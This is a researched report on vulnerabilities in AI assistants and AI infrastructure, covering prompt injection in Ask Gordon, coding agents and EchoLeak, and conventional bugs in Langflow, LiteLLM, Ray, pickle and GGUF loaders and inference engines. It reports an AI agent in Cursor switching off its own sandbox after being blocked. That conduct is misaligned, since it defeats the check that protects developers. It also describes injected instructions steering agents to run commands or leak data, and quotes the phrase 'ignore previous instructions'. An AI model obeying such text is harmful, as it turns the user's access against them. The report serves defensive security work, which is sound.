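2. Ask Gordon sent the resulting request to the gateway. The gateway handled it as a request from the user and did not check whether the user had asked for anything of the kind.
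3. The gateway called the tool, which ran the command with the user's Docker privileges. Nobody had to confirm it.

On Linux, those privileges can amount to control of the host. The assistant worked outside the containers with the user's access to Docker, so the attack did not require container isolation to fail.

The harm the label could do depended on the assistant's permissions. According to SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft*, an attacker could run commands on cloud and command-line systems. In Docker Desktop, the assistant had read-only access, so an attacker could not run commands but could steal information, including details of containers, mounted folders and the network. The assistant could send this information out in a web request.

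Noma reported the flaw on 17 September 2025, Docker fixed it on 6 November in Docker Desktop 4.50.0, and Noma made it public in February 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon*, Ask Gordon no longer displays images from addresses supplied by users, which closes one way of sending data out, and it now asks for confirmation before using any MCP tool.

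Neither change stops the model from following instructions in a label, but both cover text that arrives in other ways. The same release fixed a flaw found by another company, Pillar Security, in which the instructions were in an image's description on Docker Hub, the site where people share images. A filter for labels would have missed those instructions. Confirmation before each tool call applies wherever the text came from.

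According to Docker, the gateway also checked the origin of a tool's image, scanned traffic for passwords and keys, and logged tool calls. These features addressed different risks. A genuine tool can still carry out a request that the user never made, and a scan for passwords would not necessarily detect a description of the network.

DockerDash has no CVE, according to BeyondMachines' *Docker Patches Critical DockerDash Flaw in Ask Gordon AI Assistant*. Docker's list of security announcements goes from version 4.49.0 to 4.54.0 without mentioning it. A company that relied on CVE records or Docker's list would not have known that the November update was urgent.

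### Coding assistants

Coding assistants have more dangerous permissions than Ask Gordon had in Docker Desktop. They can usually edit files and run commands with the developer's privileges, and much of what they read comes from other people's projects. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Programmierwerkzeuge mit eigenen Lücken* (2026), a German article, reports 15 entries for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor in the National Vulnerability Database for 2026, through 29 September. The count comes from Provimedia, a company that sells a checking tool for AI-assisted programming.

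The table sorts some of the flaws by what the attacker controlled. It also includes EchoLeak, a flaw in an office assistant.

| What the attacker controlled | Flaw | What the assistant could do | Did the attack need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings files in a project | CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 in Claude Code | Run commands; send requests with the user's key | No |
| A program in a project folder | CVE-2026-63093 in Cursor for Windows | Start programs | No |
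| A disguised link to another file | GhostApproval in six assistants | Write to files outside the project | Yes |
| Instructions in text the model read | CVE-2026-50548 in Cursor | Choose the folder where its commands could write | Yes |
| A web page | Flaw in Cursor's built-in browser | Propose commands and switch off its sandbox | Yes |
| A web file in a project | SneakPeek in Claude Code Desktop | Open a preview that could read local files | Only to open the preview |
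| A remote tool server | OpenCode flaw without a CVE | Open a login address on the user's machine | No |
| An email | EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Read the user's mail and documents | Yes |

Several of these flaws did not depend on misleading a model. The two in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came from settings files that a project can include. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious project could use these files to run commands on the machine of anyone who downloaded and opened it. It could do this through hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, or through the settings for MCP servers. The commands could run before the user had agreed to trust the project.

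The other flaw exposed the key that identifies a customer to Anthropic. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* explains that a settings file could change where Claude Code sends its requests. When a user opened a project with such a file, Claude Code contacted the attacker's address before asking whether to trust the project, and could send the key along. Check Point, the company where both researchers work, warns that a thief could use the key to read or delete files in a shared workspace and run up charges. According to Expel, a security company, version 1.0.111 fixed the command flaw and version 2.0.65 fixed the key flaw.

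CVE-2026-63093 is a bug in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. When Cursor started, it looked for Git, a common programming tool, and could run a file of that name from the project folder. Anyone who opened a malicious project in the affected Windows version ran the attacker's program.

GhostApproval needs a model to follow instructions in a project that contains a symbolic link, a file name that leads to a different file. The security company Wiz put a link in a project that looked like a settings file but led to the developer's login keys for remote access. When the developer asked the assistant to set up the project, the assistant followed the project's instructions and wrote the attacker's key into the real file, which let the attacker log in without a password. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that several of the tools asked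 for approval but showed only the link's harmless name. Wiz recommends that assistants check where a link leads before asking for approval and warn about any change outside the project.

Sandboxes limit such attacks only if the agent cannot change the limits. Cursor ran its agent's commands in a sandbox that let them write only to the working folder, but before version 3.0 the agent could choose that folder. According to Mittelstand Cafe, injected instructions could make the agent choose a sensitive location and then overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox. NIST rated the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-50548, 9.8 out of 10.

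The research company Forever Security found a related problem in Cursor's built-in browser. A web page showed a harmless-looking button with a hidden command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer approved it with one key press. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that when the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack depended on the model's behavior, so it didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

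Previews in these tools have also created security holes. An ordinary browser stops a web file on the user's disk from reading other files there, but developers of coding assistants relaxed such rules so that the AI could preview a project. In OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, one file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk, including passwords and keys. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

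Noma found a similar flaw in Claude Code Desktop and named it SneakPeek. The model's only part in the attack was to open a file. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* says the preview had three layers of protection, but the program handled large files in a way that bypassed some of that protection. After Anthropic's first fix, the researchers found another way to read the files, and Anthropic released a fuller fix in version 1.30096.1.

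To attack OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, an attacker had to control an MCP server that the developer connected to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) explains that the server could supply a crafted address during login, and on Windows a command shell would run part of it, a familiar kind of command injection. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, says that checking the address's format is not enough, and that the important fix was to a library that passed addresses to the shell unsafely.

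More such flaws probably remain to be found. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that maps how an agent's parts connect, looks for routes from outside text to a sensitive action, and then tests each route on the running agent with its defences switched on. The tool confirmed 44 flaws in five popular open-source coding agents, taking about 40 minutes per agent, and 12 of the flaws had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. About 63% of the routes it proposed were real vulnerabilities.

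Aider, one of the agents, can have one model plan a change and a second model carry it out. It passed the plan to the second model with a protective check turned off. So code that treats a model's output as trustworthy can carry an attacker's text from one model to the next.

### Office assistants

Office assistants usually can't run commands, but they can read a lot of private material. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. Aim Security found that an attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The employee didn't have to click on anything in it. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material. The model could then put some of that material into the address of an image, and the employee's browser would send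 it out of the company by automatically requesting the image.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers before Aim Security published the details in June 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The attack needed only an assistant that could read a stranger's text together with private data, and whose answers could trigger a request to an outside address. It didn't need to execute any code. Docker later closed off a similar way to leak data in Ask Gordon by blocking images from user-supplied addresses.

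The more systems an assistant is connected to, the more an attacker can do through it. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Nassi and others in which an emailed invitation could be enough to locate a person, steal data and turn on a boiler.

### A bug or a lasting weakness?

David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special permissions that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking, but a language model can't make that check reliably. He therefore advises companies to treat the risk as permanent, limit what an attack could achieve, and not use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

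Ye and colleagues also criticise current defences, but their explanation leaves more room for improvement. They distinguish a model that recognises where text came from, which would resist even new attacks, from one that has only learned to refuse familiar attacks. Their measurements suggest that current models are closer to the second kind, and they cite tests in which human attackers succeeded nearly every time against models with almost perfect scores on standard benchmarks. Prompt injection might become much rarer if developers could train a model to track sources reliably. The paper does not show that this is possible, and a good benchmark score would not prove it, because attackers can keep trying new wordings.

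For now, it is more useful to treat the model's weakness to injected instructions as lasting and the attack's route through the product as a bug. Microsoft could not make its model immune to every malicious email, but it could close the route that EchoLeak used. A CVE for such a flaw identifies one route, and other injected instructions may still work after the vendor closes it.

Vendors disagree about which attack routes are their responsibility. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated GhostApproval as a vulnerability and fixed it (CVE-2026-50549 in Cursor). Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had released no fix by July 2026. Mascellino reports that Anthropic called the attack "outside our threat model", arguing that users who trust a folder and approve a change are responsible for that decision.

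Anthropic wants to leave the decision with the user, and this position has some merit. Building a stranger's software has always meant running their code, and no coding tool can make every project safe. But the argument depends on users knowing what they approve. In several of the affected tools, the approval message named a harmless file while the assistant was about to change a sensitive one. Correcting the message would still leave the decision with users, but they would know what they were approving.

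Trust prompts have a similar weakness. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports about previews because the user had already agreed to trust the folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, told Help Net Security that an assistant is unusable without that agreement, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". Anthropic was inconsistent, declining Forever's report of 23 July but accepting one that Noma filed the next day.

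These decisions affect who hears about a flaw. OpenCode's maker, Anomaly, said malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It still fixed the flaw on 28 September 2026, but without a CVE or an advisory, so security scanners could not flag the vulnerable versions. Because similar flaws can count as a vulnerability in one product and a user's mistake in another, advisory counts are a poor way to compare the safety of assistants.

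Vendors' fixes also differ in how much they achieve. Claude Code's fixes stopped particular actions from running before the user had agreed to anything, and the attacks described above no longer work on updated versions. With a confirmation step, like the one in Ask Gordon, an attack can still succeed if a person approves the action. Confirmation helps if the message is accurate and such messages are rare, but developers who see dozens a day may approve them out of habit.

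David C warns against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can always reword them. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. He also recommends recording what the model reads, writes and does, since attackers usually need several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

His strongest recommendation is to limit the model's permissions with ordinary code. He quotes a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not access the company's files until it had finished with the email. This would have stopped EchoLeak even if the model had followed every instruction in the message. But it would also stop the assistant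 from using those files to answer the stranger's question, and answering such questions is one of the main reasons companies buy these assistants.

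## Why do ordinary bugs do so much harm in AI servers and model loaders?

Attackers can exploit the larger group of flaws without using the model, so limiting the model's permissions doesn't help against them. These ordinary bugs do unusual damage in AI software because many of these products run code as part of their normal work, hold keys to other services and don't require a login by default. Some model files can also run code as soon as a program opens them.

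### Langflow's code checker

Users can edit the Python code behind each block in a Langflow flow. *Unsafe at Any Speed* (Sunkavally, 2025) calls this "remote code execution as a feature". Langflow did not sandbox the code, so it could do whatever the server program could do. A missing login check that might expose a customer list on an ordinary website could let someone run programs on a Langflow server without logging in.

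Langflow checks a user's code for errors before accepting it as a new block. In CVE-2025-3248, the function that did the checking accepted requests from anyone who could reach the server. Sunkavally, a researcher at Horizon3.ai, noticed the flaw within a few minutes of opening the source code.

The checker had Python process only the import statements and function definitions in the code it received. When Python processes a definition, it stores the function for later use, but it immediately evaluates some parts of the definition, including the default values of the function's inputs and any decorators, which are expressions that modify the function. An attacker could put commands in either place, and the server would run them during the check.

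Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* traces the flaw back to Langflow's earliest versions. A GitHub user reported it publicly in July 2023. In November 2024 another user proposed a fix, but it was not adopted because it would have broken existing features. Horizon3.ai reported the flaw again in February 2025, and version 1.3.0, released on 31 March, required users to log in before using the checker. At that time, more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet.

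The checker still ran code for anyone who was logged in. Sunkavally didn't consider this a serious problem in itself, since every Langflow user could already run code on the server. But it meant the server's safety now depended entirely on the login.

### How a web page could borrow a login

Obsidian Security then looked for a way to get past the login and found one that used the victim's own browser. A browser stores cookies, small pieces of data that show a website who is logged in, and sends them back with each request. Two browser rules normally stop other websites from exploiting this. A page from one site can't read another site's replies unless that other site permits it, and a site can mark a cookie so that the browser won't attach it to most requests from elsewhere. Langflow had relaxed both rules, and the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-34291, worked as follows:

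1. Someone with a current Langflow login visited the attacker's web page, which told the browser to ask Langflow for a renewed login.
2. The browser attached the cookie that Langflow uses for renewals. Langflow had marked this cookie as usable from other sites, and it stayed valid for up to a week.
3. Langflow sent back a new access token. Because Langflow permitted every website to read its replies, the attacker's page could read the token.
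4. The page used the token to send code to the checker, and the server ran it.

None of these settings looked dangerous alone. Langflow's main login cookie had a stricter setting, and most of the server's functions required a token that browsers don't attach automatically. The permissive rule on replies therefore seemed harmless until the researchers noticed the renewal cookie.

The attack could also reach a Langflow server on a company's private network. An outsider couldn't connect to such a server, but the requests came from an employee's browser, which could.

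Obsidian Security reported the flaw in July 2025. Langflow 1.6.0, released in September, let operators choose which websites could read its replies but left the unsafe setting as the default. The attack still worked on a default installation of the latest version when Obsidian published its findings on 5 December. Obsidian thinks the developers hesitated because stricter settings might break installations that run the web page and the server at different addresses. The developers planned safer defaults for version 1.7 and were working on a sandbox for the code checker.

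### Public flows and automatic logins

A login could not protect the flows involved in CVE-2026-33017 because they were public. The function that ran them let visitors change them, just as Langflow's login-protected function for building flows lets logged-in users. According to OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), some of the submitted code ran while the server was still assembling the flow, so an attacker didn't need a working flow.

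Langflow's developers stopped accepting flows from visitors, but the stored flows could still contain blocks that run code. Langflow therefore kept a list of blocks that public flows could not use. IBM's security bulletin *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026) reports that the list left out several agents that can run code. This flaw, CVE-2026-13448, again let strangers run code through the public function, and version 1.10.2 fixed it in July 2026. Such a list fails whenever a developer adds a dangerous block and forgets to list it. A list of permitted blocks would have been safer, because a forgotten block would not have worked in public flows.

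Langflow's default settings caused a broader problem because a feature called auto-login gave an administrator's token to anyone who asked, without a password. This is convenient for someone trying Langflow alone on a laptop, but on a shared network it lets any visitor become an administrator. The token lasted 365 days, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), and the feature was on by default in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

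With that token, a stranger could use the code checker again. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) lists this combination as CVE-2026-9198, fixed in version 1.10.1. The login requirement of March 2025 had therefore protected only servers whose operators had turned off auto-login. Sunkavally believed that most internet-facing servers required a login, which would have limited the damage. Servers on internal networks may have been less likely to require one.

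IBM found that some versions of Langflow applied their built-in administrator name and password at startup, even if the operator had configured others.

### One user's flows, another user's keys

People with legitimate Langflow accounts could exploit CVE-2026-55255. A program could ask Langflow to run a flow by name or by identifier, but Langflow checked that the flow belonged to the caller only when the request used the name. Corgea's *Langflow*, a code-scanning company's copy of the advisory, explains that any user who knew the identifier of another person's flow could therefore run it, see data it processed and use up its owner's resources.

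The fix in version 1.9.1 checks the owner in both cases. If the flow belongs to someone else, Langflow now replies that it doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use the reply to find out which identifiers are real. NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* first listed 1.9.2 as the fixed version and later corrected the number.

An earlier flaw, CVE-2026-34046, was worse. On servers with auto-login turned off, where users had to log in, any logged-in user could read, change or delete any other user's flow. Corgea notes that flows could contain plain-text keys for other services.

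Ownership checks offer little protection if every user can run Python on the server, because that code may be able to read the database directly. Langflow can encrypt the keys it stores, but the server has to decrypt them to use them. Obsidian Security points out that an intruder who can run code on the server can decrypt them too.

Obsidian Security compares the loss of such keys with the theft of access tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a chat product for sales teams. The thieves used those tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of about 700 organisations. A breach of a workflow builder shared by many customers could cause a loss on that scale. If a company runs its own builder, a breach would expose only that company, but possibly across dozens of services.

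### LiteLLM and the keys behind the gateway

Companies often install an AI gateway to keep keys safe. The LiteLLM gateway holds the real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers and gives each employee or program a substitute key, which the company can limit or cancel. This protects the real keys from careless staff but also puts them all in one place. An expert quoted by SC Media says the gateway handles every prompt and answer, so a break-in can expose confidential business and employee data as well as keys.

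Three LiteLLM flaws from 2026 show how much depends on the code that decides who may do what.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What went wrong | What the attacker could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access | The key check put the caller's key into the text of a database query | Read the database and possibly change it | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid LiteLLM key | A preview function started whatever program the caller named | Run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
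| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access | A failed key check could produce an empty identity instead of a refusal | Reach the tools connected through LiteLLM | 1.84.0 |

CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM, which inserted the caller's key into a database query instead of using a parameterised query, so a made-up key could contain part of a command. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) explains that the attacker's request reached this query through LiteLLM's error handling. The security company Sysdig, quoted by SecurityWeek, says the query ran before LiteLLM had authenticated the caller, so the attacker didn't need a valid key.

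LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, were more cautious about the effect. They wrote in *CVE-2026-42208 in LiteLLM Proxy* that it depended on the server's exposure to the network, the database's permissions and what the database contained. That is true of any SQL injection, but holding keys is one of a gateway's main purposes, so most LiteLLM databases in real use will contain something worth stealing.

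CVE-2026-42271 came from a feature that let LiteLLM users test the settings for an MCP server, which connects models to tools, before saving them. Some MCP servers run on the same machine as LiteLLM, and their settings include the command that starts them. Testing the settings ran that command. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) reports that LiteLLM checked only for a valid key and not for the user's role, so an employee with the most limited kind of key could run any command on that machine. The bug's severity score was 9.9 out of 10.

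The feature was meant to start programs, so LiteLLM couldn't remove that ability and needed to restrict the feature to administrators. LiteLLM had also failed to restrict the function that changes the gateway's own settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) reports that any logged-in user could use that function to change the configuration or make the gateway load the user's own Python code.

The third flaw arose because LiteLLM used one request field for two purposes. The field could hold either a LiteLLM key or a login token that LiteLLM was supposed to pass to a tool server behind the gateway. When the contents failed the check as a LiteLLM key, the program could treat them as a token for the tool server instead. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, LiteLLM then replaced the failed check with an empty identity and let the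 request through, so an attacker could reach the tools with an invented token. The harm depended on the tools, since a gateway connected to a weather service exposes much less than one connected to a customer database.

### Why "only on localhost" failed for Ray

Some developers avoid logins by making a service reachable only from the machine it runs on. The service listens only on localhost, the name a computer uses for itself (usually the address 127.0.0.1), so other machines cannot connect to it. A password then seems unnecessary, because only programs the user is already running can connect.

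Ray is a widely used tool for spreading Python work, such as training a model, across many processors or machines. Users submit jobs, which can contain any code. For years Ray's developers chose not to require a login for job submission because they expected operators to keep Ray on a trusted network, which on a developer's laptop usually meant localhost.

But a web browser is also a program on that laptop, and it runs scripts from every site the developer visits. The browser rule that keeps sites apart should stop those scripts from communicating freely with Ray, but an attacker can get around it with DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a network address. The attacker first points the site's name to its real address, so that the browser loads the page, and then changes the address to 127.0.0.1. Because the site's name is still the same, the browser lets the page keep sending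 requests to it, and those requests now go to the developer's own machine.

Browsers identify themselves in a field called the User-Agent, which normally begins with "Mozilla". Ray tried to block requests from browsers by rejecting any whose User-Agent began that way. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that this check was not sufficient because the web standard lets a page's script change the field. The attack worked in Firefox and Safari. If a developer opened a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, while Ray was running, the page could submit a job, which Ray ran with access to the developer's files and keys.

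Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw and added a token-based login. Version 2.52.1 strengthened the fix, according to the security company Resecurity. Corgea points out that the login was off by default, so a developer who updated Ray without turning it on still had a service that would run code for any program that could reach it.

The Ray and Langflow attacks both went through the victim's browser to reach a server the attacker couldn't connect to directly. The Langflow attack also needed the victim to be logged in, because Langflow, unlike Ray, required a login. Listening only on localhost is still worthwhile because it blocks direct connections from other machines, but it doesn't show that the user intended a request. A login token that outside web pages can't obtain would provide that evidence.

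### Model files that run code

Attackers can also get code onto a machine by publishing a model. Sites such as Hugging Face let anyone upload one, and developers often download models from people they don't know. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are only data, but the file that contains them may also contain code, which many developers don't expect.

For years, most PyTorch models came in files based on pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Because these objects can be far more complicated than lists of numbers, a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding them. Some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a Python function, so the instructions can name a function and call it. An attacker can name a function that runs commands, which then run while the file loads.

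Pickle's documentation describes this behavior, and Python's developers warn users to load only files they trust. The flaw is using pickle for files from strangers. Scanners can look for suspicious function names, but they have the same weakness as Langflow's list of forbidden blocks, because there are many ways to do the same thing in Python.

PyTorch's developers built a restricted loader that accepts only the kinds of objects a model normally needs, and made it the default in version 2.6 in January 2025. This is a much better design, but in versions up to 2.5.1, a bug let a crafted file run code even if the user had selected the restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434), so people who had followed the security advice were exposed until they updated.

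Files that avoid pickle can cause the same problem if a program treats their descriptions as instructions. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found this in three libraries:

- NeMo, NVIDIA's toolkit for building speech and language models (CVE-2025-23304)
- Uni2TS, a forecasting library from Salesforce (CVE-2026-22584)
- FlexTok, an image-processing tool from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL

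A model file usually carries metadata that the library needs to rebuild the model, such as its type and number of layers. All three libraries passed this metadata to Hydra, a configuration tool from Meta. Hydra can read the name of a Python class or function and its inputs, then call it, which spares developers from writing separate code for every type of model. But the libraries didn't restrict which names the metadata could contain, so whoever made the file could choose a function that runs commands.

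NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. All three projects now check the names against an approved list before calling anything. Hydra's developers added a warning and a list of forbidden functions, which gives less protection because Python often makes one function available under several names.

An attacker still has to persuade someone to load the file, which is why NVIDIA rated its flaw 7.8, lower than the Langflow flaws. Persuading someone isn't hard on a website where people routinely try strangers' models.

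### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to replace pickle for storing weights. A safetensors file has a header that lists each block of numbers, with its name, type, size and position, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program that only reads the weights has nothing to execute. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the format's code in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

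The safetensors header may also include free text, and the format places no limits on how a program uses it. FlexTok read its configuration from that text and passed it to Hydra. The library ran the attacker's code even though the safetensors file was valid and its reader worked correctly. In Uni2TS, the danger came from a configuration file stored next to the weights, and safetensors doesn't cover that file.

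Some models also come with Python files that define a new design. Loading such a model runs its author's code, so libraries normally require the user's explicit permission. In vLLM, a flaw meant that one type of configuration file could make it download and run code from another project even though the user had refused permission (CVE-2025-66448). Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented this, because the code was not in the weights file.

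The safetensors format also cannot detect harmful weights. If someone has trained a model to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, a safetensors file will store that model like any other. The format protects developers against one common attack, but they still need to know who made the model and which other files the library will read.

llama.cpp, a popular engine for running models on ordinary computers, uses a format called GGUF, which likewise stores weights without executable instructions. But GGUF files can contain a chat template, a short piece of text that arranges a conversation before the model receives it. The template language includes simple commands. llama-cpp-python, a library that makes the engine available to Python programs, processed these templates without a sandbox, so a template could run code on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 added the sandbox.

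### Memory errors in inference engines

An attacker can also use a file to take over a program even if the file contains no code that the program was meant to run. Python automatically checks that a program doesn't write past the end of the space set aside for a piece of data, but in C++, the language of llama.cpp, developers must ensure this themselves. If a mistake lets data from the file overwrite the address of the code to run next, the attacker may be able to choose what the program does.

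Model files give attackers many chances to cause such mistakes because they contain many sizes and positions that the engine has to read. In CVE-2025-49847, a GGUF file could give an enormous length for an entry in the model's vocabulary. llama.cpp converted the length to a smaller integer type before checking it, and the converted value could pass the check. The program then copied the data using the original length.

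Another flaw, in llama.cpp, let a carefully prepared prompt overwrite memory because the code that splits prompts into tokens compared two sizes incorrectly (CVE-2025-52566). This matters more for a public service than a bad model file does, because the operator chooses the model but anyone can send a prompt.

Engines written mainly in Python can also have memory bugs, because they rely on C++ libraries for heavy calculations. vLLM, for example, lets users send a prompt as a prepared set of numbers instead of text. PyTorch 2.8 turned off some checks on such data by default, and vLLM didn't perform them itself. A malformed request could therefore write outside the intended memory, crash the server and perhaps run code (CVE-2025-62164).

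Memory errors are usually harder to exploit than Langflow's flaws. Modern operating systems place data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can easily crash an engine may need a second flaw to take control of it. A crash still does a lot of harm, though, because one engine often serves everyone in a company.

Large engines can also be attacked through the messages their own parts send each other. A model too big for one machine runs on several, which exchange data as they work. vLLM used pickle for some of these messages, and in one configuration it accepted them from any machine that could connect, so an attacker could send a pickle message that ran code (CVE-2025-32444, rated 10 out of 10). The developers had designed the channel for trusted machines, much as Ray's developers had with job submission, but the software did not restrict it to them.

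### Is this only young software growing up?

Many of these products are only a few years old, and their developers have had to add features quickly. The flaws may become rare as the projects mature, as happened with older web software. There is some support for this. LiteLLM learned of CVE-2026-42208 through a programme that pays researchers for reports, and released a fix before publishing the advisory. According to IBM's *Code Injection via Custom Component Endpoint with Authentication Bypass*, Langflow's developers began checking the code of custom blocks against known fingerprints. This addresses the cause better than another login check would.

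Langflow's CVE count also makes its record look somewhat worse than it is. Sunkavally considered several early ones questionable because they assumed the attacker already had a login or the operator had turned logins off, and any Langflow user could run code anyway. The two auto-login CVEs cover the same unsafe default.

But the history of the code checker doesn't fit a simple story of growing up. Strangers had three different routes to the same function:

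| Route to the code checker | When someone reported it | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| No login at all | July 2023 | Required a login from version 1.3.0, March 2025 |
| A login borrowed through the victim's browser | July 2025 | Added optional settings in 1.6.0 and planned safer defaults for 1.7 |
| An administrator token from auto-login | By March 2026, in the advisory for CVE-2026-33017 | Fixed it in 1.10.1, July 2026 |

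Each fix closed one route but left the function able to run code. Attempts to restrict the code itself were also incomplete. Langflow's Python block was supposed to offer only approved modules, with a mathematics module as the default, but this restriction stopped very little. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains that Python automatically added its built-in functions, including ones that can open files and load any other module.

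LiteLLM had a milder case of the same inconsistency. It lets administrators write Python rules that check prompts and answers. The function for testing a rule restricted what its code could do, but the functions for saving and using a rule did not apply those restrictions, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026). Only privileged users could exploit this, and the severity score was 2.1.

Flaws also spread when projects copy code from one another. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference engines, including vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, had the same unsafe use of pickle for messages between machines. Some of the code was nearly identical, and SGLang's developers had noted in a comment that they adapted their file from vLLM. Meta had fixed the same mistake in its Llama Stack software a year earlier, but that could not help projects whose developers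 didn't know they shared the problem.

Age alone doesn't explain Ray's lack of a login either. Its developers released Ray in 2017 and deliberately kept it without a login for eight years. Conflicts with what users wanted often held up fixes in Langflow, too. The fix proposed in 2024 would have broken existing features, and stricter cookie settings might have broken some installations.

Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running Python in a browser, shows that developers can resolve this conflict. It also runs code by design, and early versions started without a login. Since version 4.3, released in 2016, it has required a token by default. Users hardly notice, because when it starts on their own machine it opens the browser with the token already in place. Developers of AI software could do the same. A token requirement would have blocked the Ray attack and the default route into Langflow,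 but not the LiteLLM flaws, which were in the login and permission checks themselves. Langflow and LiteLLM will also keep running code and storing keys even as they mature, because customers use them for that, so a single missed check will still do more harm there than in most other software.

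## Which of these bugs have attackers used?

Attackers have used only a small share of the known flaws in AI-powered software. CISA's KEV catalogue, the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used or tried to use, has at least 14 entries for AI products and closely related tools. All 14 are ordinary bugs that can be attacked without deceiving a language model. In the break-ins that researchers have described, the intruders mostly stole keys and passwords or used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

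### AI products in CISA's catalogue

One of the entries dates from May 2025 and the other 13 from March to November 2026.

| Added | Product | Flaw | How the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Code sent to the code checker without a login |
| 11 March 2026 | n8n, a workflow builder | CVE-2025-68613 | Code in a workflow's formulas |
| 25 March 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | Code sent in place of a public flow |
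| 23 April 2026 | Marimo, a Python notebook | CVE-2026-39987 | Commands sent to the notebook server |
| 8 May 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | A made-up key that contains a database command |
| 21 May 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | A web page that borrows a user's login |
| 8 June 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | A command in the settings for a tool server |
| July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | The identifier of another user's flow |
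| July 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-0770 | Code sent without a login |
| 5 August 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | An administrator token that the server gives to anyone |
| August 2026 | Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | A web page opened in a developer's browser |
| 2 September 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59822 | An invented login token |
| 2 September 2026 | Kestra, a tool for scheduling automated jobs | CVE-2026-49869 | A command injected into the operating system |
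| November 2026 | MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images with AI | CVE-2026-133968 | A crafted file path |

Marimo and Kestra are borderline cases, since many people use them without AI. Without them, 12 entries remain, half of them for Langflow.

One of Langflow's entries, CVE-2026-55255, is a seemingly minor flaw that lets someone who already has an account run another user's flow. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, lists it in the same batch as flaws in Adobe's web software and two website add-ons. Requiring an account gave little protection on Langflow servers that still had auto-login on, because those servers let any visitor in as an administrator.

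Two of the attacks, the Langflow login theft and the Ray attack, worked only if someone was deceived into opening a malicious page or a page with a malicious advertisement. Paganini (2026) reported the Ray entry on 18 August in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*.

Prompt injection isn't in the table, but that is weak evidence that attackers don't use it. CISA can list only flaws that have a CVE, and neither DockerDash nor the OpenCode flaw had one. Attacks on servers are also much easier to observe. A researcher can put a decoy Langflow server on the internet and record every command that strangers send to it, but has no similar way to see an email that misleads another company's AI office assistant.

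Attackers may also prefer the server bugs because the same request works on every unpatched Langflow server, while an injected instruction may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

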